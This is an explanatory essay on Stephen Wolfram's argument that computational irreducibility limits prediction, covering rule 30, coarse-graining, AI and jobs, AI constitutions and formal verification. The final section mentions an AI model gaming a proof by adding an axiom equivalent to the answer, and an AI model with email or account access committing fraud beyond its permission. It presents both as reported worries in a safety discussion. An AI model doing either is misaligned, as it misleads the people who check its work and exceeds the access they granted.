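# Stephen Wolfram's argument that computational irreducibility keeps AI from ending human history

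## The essay and the idea of computational irreducibility

*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) is an essay by Stephen Wolfram about what is left for people to do, and what may happen to them, once AI systems can do most human tasks. Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who runs Wolfram Research, the company that makes Mathematica, the Wolfram Language and the answer engine Wolfram|Alpha. The essay's main ideas come from his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), which is about how very simple programs can produce complicated behaviour.

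Wolfram published the essay on 15 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown that a machine could write passable prose. Wolfram Media (2026), the group's publishing arm, lists an ebook edition for summer 2026 with the same eleven section headings. In September 2026, Wolfram's company website still marked the ebook "Coming Soon" and did not mention any changes to the text.

Wolfram concludes that automation will never cover everything, so people will always have choices to make where it stops. He also thinks that nobody will be able to guarantee how advanced AI systems behave, and that no single AI can end up best at everything. In the long run he expects many AIs to coexist with each other and with humanity, roughly as humanity now coexists with nature. He does not promise that this will be safe, and he grants that things may go differently in the shorter term. He calls the essay a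 "snapshot of my current thinking" that is bound to be incomplete, because computational irreducibility also limits how well anyone can forecast history.

That obstacle is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible when nobody can find its outcome with much less work than it takes to run it step by step.

### Two rules and one black cell

The idea is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that a fixed rule updates in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such "elementary" rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. The rows below show the first steps of two of these rules, each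 started from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

In rule 90 the new cell is left XOR right, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each black cell therefore passes its colour one place to the left and one place to the right, and two contributions that land on the same cell cancel. To find the colour of a cell at step *t* and position *x*, it is enough to count the left-right paths that lead there from the starting cell and check whether the count is odd:

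$$c_t(x) = \binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

when *t* + *x* is even and *x* lies between −*t* and *t*; all other cells are white. This is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black.

In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Édouard Lucas found a quick test for whether a binomial coefficient is odd. When both numbers are written in binary, "*n* choose *k*" is odd exactly when every 1 in *k* sits in a place where *n* also has a 1. At step 5, position 1, *n* is 5 (101 in binary) and *k* is 3 (011). The middle digit of *k* is 1 where *n* has 0, so the coefficient is even (it is 10) and the cell is white. For a cell at step one million, the same test compares two numbers of at most twenty binary digits, whereas running the rule that far takes on the order of a trillion cell updates. Rule 90 is about as reducible as a process can be. Its picture is correspondingly orderly, and Rowland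 (2006) notes in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that each part resembles the whole.

Rule 30 differs slightly from rule 90, setting each new cell to left XOR (centre OR right). Path-counting no longer works because when one input to the OR is 1, the other makes no difference, so the contributions of separate cells don't simply add up. The result is a triangle with some stripes on the left and apparent disorder over most of the rest. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody knows a formula for it comparable to the one for rule 90.

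### What nobody has proved about rule 30

The lack of a known shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30's pattern: whether it stays non-periodic for ever, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least on the order of *n* units of work.

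The column does not start repeating within its first billion cells, and 500,025,038 of those cells, very nearly half, are black. These results suggest that the same holds for the rest of the column, but they don't prove it.

The periodicity question has seen the most progress. In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that two neighbouring columns of rule 30 determine the column to their left, and so every column further left. If both columns repeated, everything to their left would repeat as well, which the single-cell start rules out. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column can settle permanently on one colour, whatever finite set of black cells the pattern starts from. The question remains open for periods of two or more.

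Only the third question bears directly on irreducibility. Computing the *n*th cell of the centre column by running the rule directly takes about *n*² cell updates, and nobody has shown that a method taking fewer than *n* steps is impossible. Partial results exclude small versions of particular shortcuts. For example, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, needs at least 8,191 states to output that cell from the binary digits of *n*, read lowest first. Some non-repeating sequences need only two. This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out larger machines or any other kind of method.

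The *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent project working on the first problem, listed all three problems as open in October 2026. So the standard example of computational irreducibility has not been proven irreducible. Even a proof that *n* is the minimum would still allow a method that beats direct running by a factor of *n*, or a factor of a million at step one million.

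### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram expects irreducibility far beyond rule 30 because of the Principle of Computational Equivalence, a hypothesis in his book *A New Kind of Science*. It holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. In Wolfram's view, a brain, a computer and a weather system can all do the same kinds of computation.

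The book was widely read and won what Reason, in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, called "surprising popular acclaim". Scientific reviewers, including the physicist Steven Weinberg and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, were less enthusiastic.

In the essay, Wolfram derives irreducibility directly from the Principle. He treats a system's evolution as a computation, and any attempt to predict it, whether with a brain, mathematics or a computer, as another computation. To jump ahead, the predictor would have to be computationally more sophisticated than the system, and according to the Principle it isn't. So in general the predictor can do no better than go through the same steps.

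I think most readers will find that persuasive at first, but it needs another premise.

 

Two machines can be capable of exactly the same computations and still differ enormously in how many steps they take. If a computer adds two large numbers by counting up one at a time, a schoolchild who knows column addition will finish first, even though no machine can compute more than the computer can. Equal capability therefore does not rule out shortcuts unless complicated systems also waste few of their steps, and the Principle as Wolfram states it in the essay does not establish that they do.

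Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are features that can be predicted by a shortcut. His example is a pattern whose leftmost cell is always black. He presents the infinite number of pockets as a consequence of irreducibility itself, but does not derive it in the essay. A weak version is easy to derive, because a pattern grown from one cell is at most 2*n* + 1 cells wide at step *n*, which gives one safe prediction for every *n*.

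Rule 30 has more interesting pockets than that. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the colours along any diagonal that runs alongside the pattern's right edge go round in a cycle, and the cycle's length is always a power of two. There are infinitely many of these diagonals. But the periods become enormous (the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows), and the centre column keeps crossing into deeper diagonals, so the endless supply of pockets does not help answer the prize questions. Wolfram's inference that inventions and discoveries will never run out requires pockets that somebody cares about, and having infinitely many pockets does not guarantee that.

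### Theorems and hypotheses

Some related results have been proven mathematically. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, one could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, which is a contradiction. Matthew Cook, while working for Wolfram, proved that rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules, is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Some questions about rule 110's long-term behavior are therefore undecidable too.

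Both results concern behavior over an unlimited future. They leave open how quickly someone could work out the state of rule 110 at step one million from a given start. Running the rule for a million steps will always give the answer, but there may be a faster way. Complexity theorists have separately proved that some computational problems cannot be solved much faster than a certain number of steps, so there are hard limits on shortcuts. It is not known which familiar systems are subject to them.

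The Principle and the claim that most natural and social processes are irreducible are both hypotheses. Even for cellular automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, say Wolfram based the hypothesis that most complex-looking rules are irreducible on numerical experiments. To support the Principle, Wolfram cites a prize he offered in 2007 for determining whether a very small Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape, was universal. Within months someone won it by proving that the machine was. This is good evidence that tiny programs can have great computing power, but much weaker evidence about storms or economies, for which nobody has a comparable proof.

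### Predicting the large scale

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld also raised the main technical challenge to the conclusions people draw from irreducibility. Physicists rarely want every detail of a system. They can find the pressure of a gas, for example, without tracking each molecule. So Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the large-scale behaviour of a cellular automaton might be predictable even where its individual cells are not.

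Their method is called coarse-graining. They cut the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with one new cell, using a fixed table *P* that discards some of the information. Then they searched for a second automaton, *B*, that runs directly on the new cells and stays in step with the original, *A*. They required an exact match for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*:

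$$P\left(f_A^{\,N t}(a)\right) = f_B^{\,t}\left(P(a)\right)$$

Here *f* is one update of the automaton in question. Running *A* for *Nt* steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and then running *B* for *t* steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a match for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. In their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that these failures were due to limited computing power rather than anything deeper.

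The figure of 240 is easy to overinterpret, because a coarser automaton is not necessarily more predictable. Rule 105, for instance, becomes rule 150, which is about as complex. Rule 146 does become more predictable. Its pattern looks random, but if its cells are grouped in threes, and each group counts as black only when all three cells are black, it becomes rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so wide black regions shrink from the edges at a steady rate and one can calculate when they will vanish. The fine detail remains disordered. However, nobody has proved rule 146 irreducible.

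Rule 110 is the elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld count as proven irreducible, because it is universal. They treat irreducibility and undecidability as interchangeable, which is looser than the definition above. The predictable description they found for rule 110 contains almost no information, and they call it trivial themselves. The sequence 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so an automaton that tracks only that sequence goes blank after one step. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), which applies their work to economies and societies, overstates the result by describing rule 110 as "a much simpler predictable system" after coarse-graining.

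The 2006 paper gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its designers left some entries in the rule table open, and these can be filled in so that the automaton coarse-grains to one with four colours in which every cell keeps its colour. The coarse version captures three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything more complicated. So at least some systems with undecidable behaviour have large-scale features that are predictable and not entirely trivial, though the paper's researchers partly chose this system. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity.

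Wolfram would probably reply that they have found pockets of reducibility, which he says must exist anyway. In *A New Kind of Science* he had already allowed for what he called "superficial reducibility". The reply is fair, but if a pocket can include all the large-scale behaviour that anyone wants to know about, calling a system irreducible does not settle whether a particular question about it has a quick answer. Wolfram grants that AI, too, may have "particular computationally reducible features one can be sure about". Any conclusion he draws about AI from irreducibility therefore needs a separate reason to think that the feature in question lies outside the pockets.

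## Why Wolfram expects people to keep having work

Wolfram's first conclusion about AI is that people will not run out of things to do. Irreducibility alone can't deliver this, as Wolfram grants, because there could always be more computations to run and still none that anybody cares about. His fuller argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nature and society develop in computationally irreducible ways, so nobody can foresee everything that will happen in them.
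2. Any automation that people have already set up will therefore sooner or later meet a situation it does not cover.
3. If people care about anything at all, even just not going extinct, some of those situations will eventually matter to them, and someone will have to go beyond the existing automation. Wolfram calls the work and choices that lie there the "frontier".
4. At the frontier there are infinitely many possible paths, more than any amount of computing power can explore, and no theory can derive the right one.
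5. So someone, or something, has to choose.
6. People can choose on the basis of their own biological and cultural history. AIs that are purely digital can't, because they have to "get their goals from outside".

Unpredictable events may not leave the gaps in automation that Wolfram expects. Irreducibility limits prediction, but a system can often deal with an event it did not predict. A driver can't foresee the traffic ten minutes ahead, but copes by watching and reacting. Automation that follows a fixed list of cases will meet a case that isn't on the list. But an AI that can work out a response to a new situation might not need a person's help, and Wolfram gives no separate reason to think it would respond badly. Still, no system seems likely to handle everything well, so there will probably always be some limit to what automation can handle.

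### Old jobs and new ones

Wolfram takes his main examples from the history of automation. A century ago, the spread of the telephone put more and more people to work as switchboard operators. Automatic switching eliminated those jobs but made possible a much larger telecommunications industry, which he says employs vastly more people than ever worked the switchboards. Computers likewise replaced the clerks who added up columns of figures. But because computers made complex calculations easy, finance and regulation became more complex, which also created jobs. His example of an unforeseen gap is computer security. Connecting all the computers created a new problem and a new occupation to deal with it, though someone might have expected the connections to leave no more work to do.

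Wolfram acknowledges that the new jobs often come after a delay and need different skills. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced American switchboard operators through census records. Ten years after their city's exchange went automatic, the operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in a worse-paid occupation. Young women who entered the labour market after the change found about as much work as those who had entered before it.

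In his 2023 essay, Wolfram predicted that AI would create jobs managing and checking a coming flood of customised text, as well as jobs for "AI wranglers", "AI psychologists" and prompt engineers, who write the instructions that get a language model to do what someone wants. Prompt engineering was then a few months old as an occupation. In a live question-and-answer session in March 2026, he said it "was a thing" until it became "somewhat automated" and prompts became easier to write. He did not know whether AI psychologists, who would explain why an AI did what it did, were "going to be a big thing or not". He gave no employment figures for either occupation. He also proposed a new job, the "computationalist", who works out what a piece of software should do and leaves the coding to AI.

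This fits the cycle Wolfram describes, in which technology creates an occupation and later automates it. But here the cycle took about three years, whereas he says large changes in the number of jobs have always taken decades. Workers can retrain once in a generation, but retraining every three years is harder, especially if AI learns the new job at the same time.

Wolfram does not expect manual work to stay with people either. In 2023, construction, warehouse work and food preparation still needed human hands because nobody had built a good general-purpose robot. Wolfram was "quite sure" that someone would, "perhaps quite suddenly", and that most of these jobs would then disappear. He thought cheap manual work would create new demand, for instance for houses that people routinely put up and take down. He makes no firm exception for pilots, carers and teachers. Their value seems to lie partly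 in their being human, but somebody may find another way to provide what matters about them. He thinks the frontier is permanent, though the jobs on it may change.

### What the job records can show

Wolfram ends the essay with US Census Bureau data on people's occupations since 1850. Just over half of all jobs were in agriculture then, compared with only a few percent today. Construction and property maintenance kept roughly the same share for a century and a half, which Wolfram suggests is because builders used automation to put up more complex buildings. Health care, engineering and education grew, and information technology jobs appeared in the mid-1950s and grew rapidly. Employment also spread across more kinds of job. Wolfram reads this diversity as "a reflection of the inevitable presence of computational irreducibility".

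These records are good evidence that a country can automate most of its largest industry without leaving its people idle, but they provide hardly any evidence about irreducibility. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and more on other things, which creates jobs in other industries. That would happen even in a perfectly predictable economy. To test his explanation, Wolfram would need a case where it predicts something that the ordinary economic explanation does not.

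The records also come from a period when machines had little language, judgement or dexterity, so people who lost one task to a machine could move to others that needed those abilities. The records can't show what happens once machines have those abilities too.

His other source, the American Heritage Time Use Study, uses diaries in which randomly chosen people recorded how they spent their day. Among people in paid work, average working hours have barely changed in half a century. Among people without paid work, time spent on "media & computing" has risen significantly, to nearly six hours a day for men. Wolfram mainly concludes that Americans' use of time has stayed "rather stable" while computers came to outnumber people. That is fair, but the six-hour figure is a slight problem for his argument, because it suggests that people with free time may spend a lot of it on screens rather than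 on choosing where civilisation should go next.

### Why a frontier need not mean jobs

The argument is weakest on jobs, because a permanent frontier wouldn't guarantee that people will work there or that the work will pay.

The economist David Autor and his co-authors examined eight decades of census job titles and found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940, which supports Wolfram's history. But they also found that new titles appear mainly where technology makes workers' output more valuable or where demand grows, and that automating an occupation's tasks slows the appearance of new titles.

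Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation takes tasks from people, which they call displacement, and new tasks in which people have the advantage bring labour back in, which they call reinstatement. In their model, the two need not balance. They estimated that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.5 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by about as much. Over the next thirty years, all before ChatGPT, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35 percent.

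Reinstatement also depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that if AI can do everything better than people, and ends up with every job it does better, it will also take any new jobs it leads to, even if the supply of frontiers is endless. theahura allows one exception, for things that people buy because a human made them, but compares that market to the one for hand-carved souvenirs.

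A less productive worker can still get the job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a computer can produce 100 reports or 10 designs, and a person can produce two reports or one design. A design takes the computer as long as ten reports, but takes the person only as long as two, so if computer time is scarce it makes sense to leave some designs to the person. But a customer won't pay the person more for a design than the price of the six minutes of computer time it would take. If that is a few cents, people will still have work at the frontier, but they won't be able to live on the pay.

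Wolfram writes little about wages. He points out that people do many things for pleasure or company, and he concludes that there will always be something they can "meaningfully" do. That claim is easier to defend than one about jobs, and it would be true even if hardly anyone earned a living from work.

### The labour market up to late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations more and less exposed to generative AI. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. They found no such fall among experienced workers.

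In August 2026 they extended the data to June of that year. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19 percent. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19 percent short of keeping pace. So nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. On the same measure the gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. (The earlier figure of 16 percent adjusts for firms, so it does not belong in this series.)

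The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and they have not been pushing more young workers out. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Part of the trend also began before generative AI was widely used. The estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation.

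Other researchers are divided. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to further studies from the United States and Britain that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found in a national household survey that recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly in the summer of 2026, relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who said they wanted a job but had stopped looking. It conflicts less directly with the payroll study than it seems to, because a graduate who can't find a programming job may take a different one and never be counted as unemployed.

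The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 how AI had affected their jobs. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 percent said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI. This seems especially favorable to Wolfram's argument, but the percentages represent only about 38 and 75 people. The question about losing a job also misses people whom employers didn't hire in the first place, which is where the payroll data show the change.

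Erik Brynjolfsson was fairly optimistic in August 2026. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) relays a Washington Post interview in which he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and expected unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range, even with enormously more capable AI. He was more worried about beginners, since firms that don't hire them now won't have experienced staff later. In March 2026 Wolfram expected AI to take over the middle range of many professions and affect the top much less. That raises the same problem, because people usually have to work in the middle of a profession before they reach the top.

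Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) explains the lack of mass job losses differently from Wolfram. Its main example is radiology. Ten years earlier, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than radiologists could. More than 500 AI imaging products now have clearance from the US regulator, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent, explain results and sign reports. In their book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks, and that AI can automate one task without automating the job.

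On this account, radiologists have kept their jobs because their existing tasks are hard to separate, and no new frontier of work had to open up. That protects them only until AI can do all the tasks together. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects jobs to change radically but argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. He holds this view even though he takes seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself, and accepts that it could make AI's future effects very different from its past ones. The evidence so far fits Wolfram's forecast, but it also fits these other explanations, and it comes from a time when AI could not yet do most jobs in full.

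### Goals, questions and mathematics

Wolfram expects people to keep having work at the frontier because, he writes, defining what people would consider goals is the one fundamental thing AIs can't do, "almost by definition". A computer follows its rules, but something outside it has to give it a goal. Human goals come from evolution and culture, and he thinks an AI would have to share other features of human life, such as moving around and being mortal, to take part in that history.

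The claim is nearly true by definition because it concerns goals that people would recognise as their own, but it doesn't follow that people have to choose them. A model trained on billions of pages of human writing has learned much of the history Wolfram has in mind, and it may be able to suggest goals that people would happily accept. Wolfram notes that AIs already recommend what people should read and do, and he imagines brain implants that turn people into "puppets of the AI". Even if people do need to set the goals, one person can set them for a very large number of machines, so the need might not create many jobs.

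Mathematics is a good test of this, because in 2026 AI became very good at solving problems that people had chosen. In 2023 Wolfram had called ChatGPT's computation "quite shallow", because data passes through the neural network once, without the loops that let an ordinary program run as long as it needs. He suspected that feeding the model's text back into it could in principle allow any computation, but only in a very long-winded way. In another live session, recorded in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said that language models, like people, can't run code in their heads and have to use other software for that.

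Progress since then has been very fast. In *The Future of Mathematics*, the mathematician and philosopher Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. In a November talk, he described how it "suddenly became very good at proving theorems". A week later, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The formal proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

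AI's success at hard mathematics does not strictly refute Wolfram's claim about shallow computation, though anyone who took "shallow" to mean that AI could not do such mathematics was wrong. He thought that brains specialise in shallow computation too, and brains had managed a lot of mathematics. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and use other programs, so they have the loops and tools that he found missing in the bare network.

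Wolfram (2026) defends the role of human mathematicians in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, published in September. He argues that great mathematics is defined above all by "the questions it asks", and that human imagination guides which ones to ask. He remembers similar talk of mathematics becoming pointless when his company released Mathematica in 1988. Mathematicians began using the program to work out symbolic integrals and went on to do more advanced things. Many mathematicians describe their aim in a way that supports his argument. An essay in Boston Review quotes the Fields Medallist William Thurston, who wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". If that is the aim, mathematicians still have plenty to do after a proof of 17 million lines is finished.

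But computers can generate questions too, and did so long before language models. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that produced conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. One conjecture was that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the number of points in the largest set with no line between any two of them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature should be much better than Graffiti at predicting which questions mathematicians would find interesting.

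Wolfram could answer that human interest is still the standard for choosing questions. Oberbrunner, in *Morning Coffee*, wonders what mathematics would interest AIs that had developed their own goals. On Wolfram's view, people might not recognise the result as anything they care about. That may be right, but if AI can both propose and answer the questions, people only have to say which ones they like, which is far less work than doing the research.

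Wolfram's argument also leaves open who would pay for the work. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) sees a consensus forming that journals should judge a paper by its mathematics, however much of it came from AI. Hiring and tenure committees have long treated publications as a sign of a person's ability, and Baker asks how they should evaluate anyone now. Wolfram explains why people might still want to do mathematics, but his explanation gives universities little reason to employ as many mathematicians as before.

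## Why Wolfram says AI behaviour cannot be guaranteed

Wolfram's second conclusion is that nobody can be completely sure an AI won't do something terrible. If an AI's behaviour is computationally irreducible, the only way to find out what it will do is to run it, so nobody can establish in advance that it will "never do anything bad". The same problem arises if the AI is simple but its surroundings are irreducible. The only systematic remedy he sees is to make the AI reducible, which would prevent it from using the full power of computation. He told Reason in an interview that an AI restricted to predictable behaviour "can't do very much".

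Wolfram held this view well before ChatGPT. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (2016), he described a cellular automaton that is deterministic but seems to have free will, "because we can never know what it's going to do".

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, so they can't guarantee how an AI will behave. Wolfram says that if an earthquake unlike any on record struck, people would learn only then how an AI handles it. He also thinks nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic definition of the word, though nobody can prove that about human leaders either. He suspects people find human leaders more comforting because those leaders would also suffer from their own mistakes.

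In 2021 the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a formal version of the argument. Suppose a tester could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any harmless program *T*, we could write a new program that runs *T* and then harms people if *T* stops. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops, so the tester could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve.

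This rules out a single tester that works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove something about one particular program, and engineers can choose which program to build.

### Three ways to instruct an AI

The easiest way to tell an AI what to do is in natural language. With a word like "chair", people can refer to what they care about without describing an arrangement of atoms. But Wolfram points out that when people try to make natural language precise, it becomes as elaborate as a legal contract.

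People can also give the AI examples to follow, as they do when training a neural network. The AI then has to extrapolate to new cases, and nobody can predict how. People also can't tell, in general, whether a given set of examples could produce a system that makes a particular mistake.

Wolfram prefers computational language, a formal language that describes things in the world precisely enough to compute with. People can read instructions written in it, and every term has an exact meaning. Even so, he says, it may be hard to write instructions that cover every case, and nobody will be able to work out all their consequences.

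Wolfram calls the Wolfram Language, which his company sells, the only true computational language. In a live question-and-answer session, he said that people who want to understand what they are computing "absolutely need us". His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. He describes people accepting 300 lines of AI-written code that they don't understand, and mistakes would be easier to find in shorter, more readable code. But a formal language helps most with things that already have exact definitions, such as countries or integrals. Someone would still have to define "harm", and the AI would follow a bad definition exactly. Wolfram expects some terms to stay fuzzy and to depend on examples and neural networks, so the AI would still have to extrapolate beyond those examples.

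### A constitution for AIs

Wolfram thinks that if AIs are going to run much of the world, people will need an AI constitution, a written set of principles for AIs to follow. He had already published an essay on the idea in October 2016. He doesn't think there is a single right constitution. An AI that imitated what people do would copy their bad behaviour, and if it followed their aspirations instead, someone would have to choose whose. There are also trade-offs that no theory settles, such as whether to prefer a decision that is very good for 99 percent of people and very bad for the rest, or one that is fairly good for 60 percent and fairly bad for 40. He expects different groups to adopt different constitutions.

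He also thinks that any constitution will have gaps, citing a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Adding one of those statements as an axiom leaves new gaps. Wolfram treats ethical principles as axioms and infers that they will leave some ethical questions undecided, however many principles people add. He makes a similar argument from the halting problem. People might want to reject any constitution that would lead the AIs to die out or repeat themselves for ever, but in general they can't tell which ones would.

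Gödel's theorem is poor support for this. It concerns statements about numbers, which practical moral questions may not resemble at all. A code of conduct can also cover every case by including a default, such as "if the rules give no answer within a minute, do nothing and ask a person". Doing nothing may be a terrible answer if the house is on fire, but the theorem does not concern whether answers are good.

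Wolfram is right that a fixed set of rules will run into situations its writers did not foresee, but this can be shown more simply, without Gödel. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park applies to roller skates or toy cars. Whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about them.

Courts and legislatures deal with such cases by adding what Wolfram calls "patches". He fears people will have no opportunity to add them once AIs run everything autonomously under their constitution. People might recognise a bad result as a bug, but the AI would just be following its axioms. He doesn't think a constitution that revised itself would solve this, because nobody could predict whether the revisions would be right.

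Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023, two months after Wolfram's essay, and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Wolfram had predicted this kind of failure, but Anthropic wrote the new document in ordinary prose rather than a more formal language, and explained the reasons behind its principles. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) notes that "harm" is too ill-defined for traditional programming, which is one reason to prefer natural language.

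Anthropic gives up precision with this approach, because nobody can deduce from the document exactly what Claude will do. But the company can still rewrite the document and retrain the model. Wolfram's fear about patches would come true only if people could no longer do this, or stopped noticing when they needed to.

### What a proof can guarantee

Engineers have proved important properties of some real programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the computer-checked proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about twenty person-years, including work on the tools, and it assumes that the hardware, compiler and a small amount of low-level code work correctly. Researchers later proved that seL4 also stops programs from changing one another's data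 without permission.

Wolfram responds to examples like this by saying that such systems give up computational power. The code of seL4 is much simpler than an AI. But seL4 can host any program that fits on the machine, including one that runs rule 110, and the protection holds whatever that program computes. The hosted program loses access to other programs' data, but it can still do any computation it could do before. Similarly, if an AI chooses a thermostat's temperature and one extra line of code replaces anything above 25 degrees with 25, the setting will never exceed 25, however irreducible the AI is.

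To get this kind of guarantee, people mostly give up usefulness. In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram describes realising that if he let ChatGPT run code on his computer, it might log into his accounts and send emails. He could forbid it to modify any file, but then it couldn't do much of what he wanted it for.

People can sometimes check an AI's results without limiting the AI. Wolfram complains that a language model asked for a mathematical proof may add a new axiom that is "tantamount to just writing down the answer". If the proof is in Lean, Lean can list every axiom the proof depends on, so people can find the added axiom without predicting what the model will do.

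The harder problem is that many of the things people fear from AI cannot be specified exactly. The rule "do not harm anyone" is less precise than "do not change this file". An AI allowed to send email could use it for fraud without breaking any rule about files.

Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to a model that writes answers of limited length on a finite machine, because such a model has only finitely many possible behaviours. But there are still far too many possible prompts to test. If there are 100,000 possible tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody has found a way to prove most of what people would want to know about a large language model, either.

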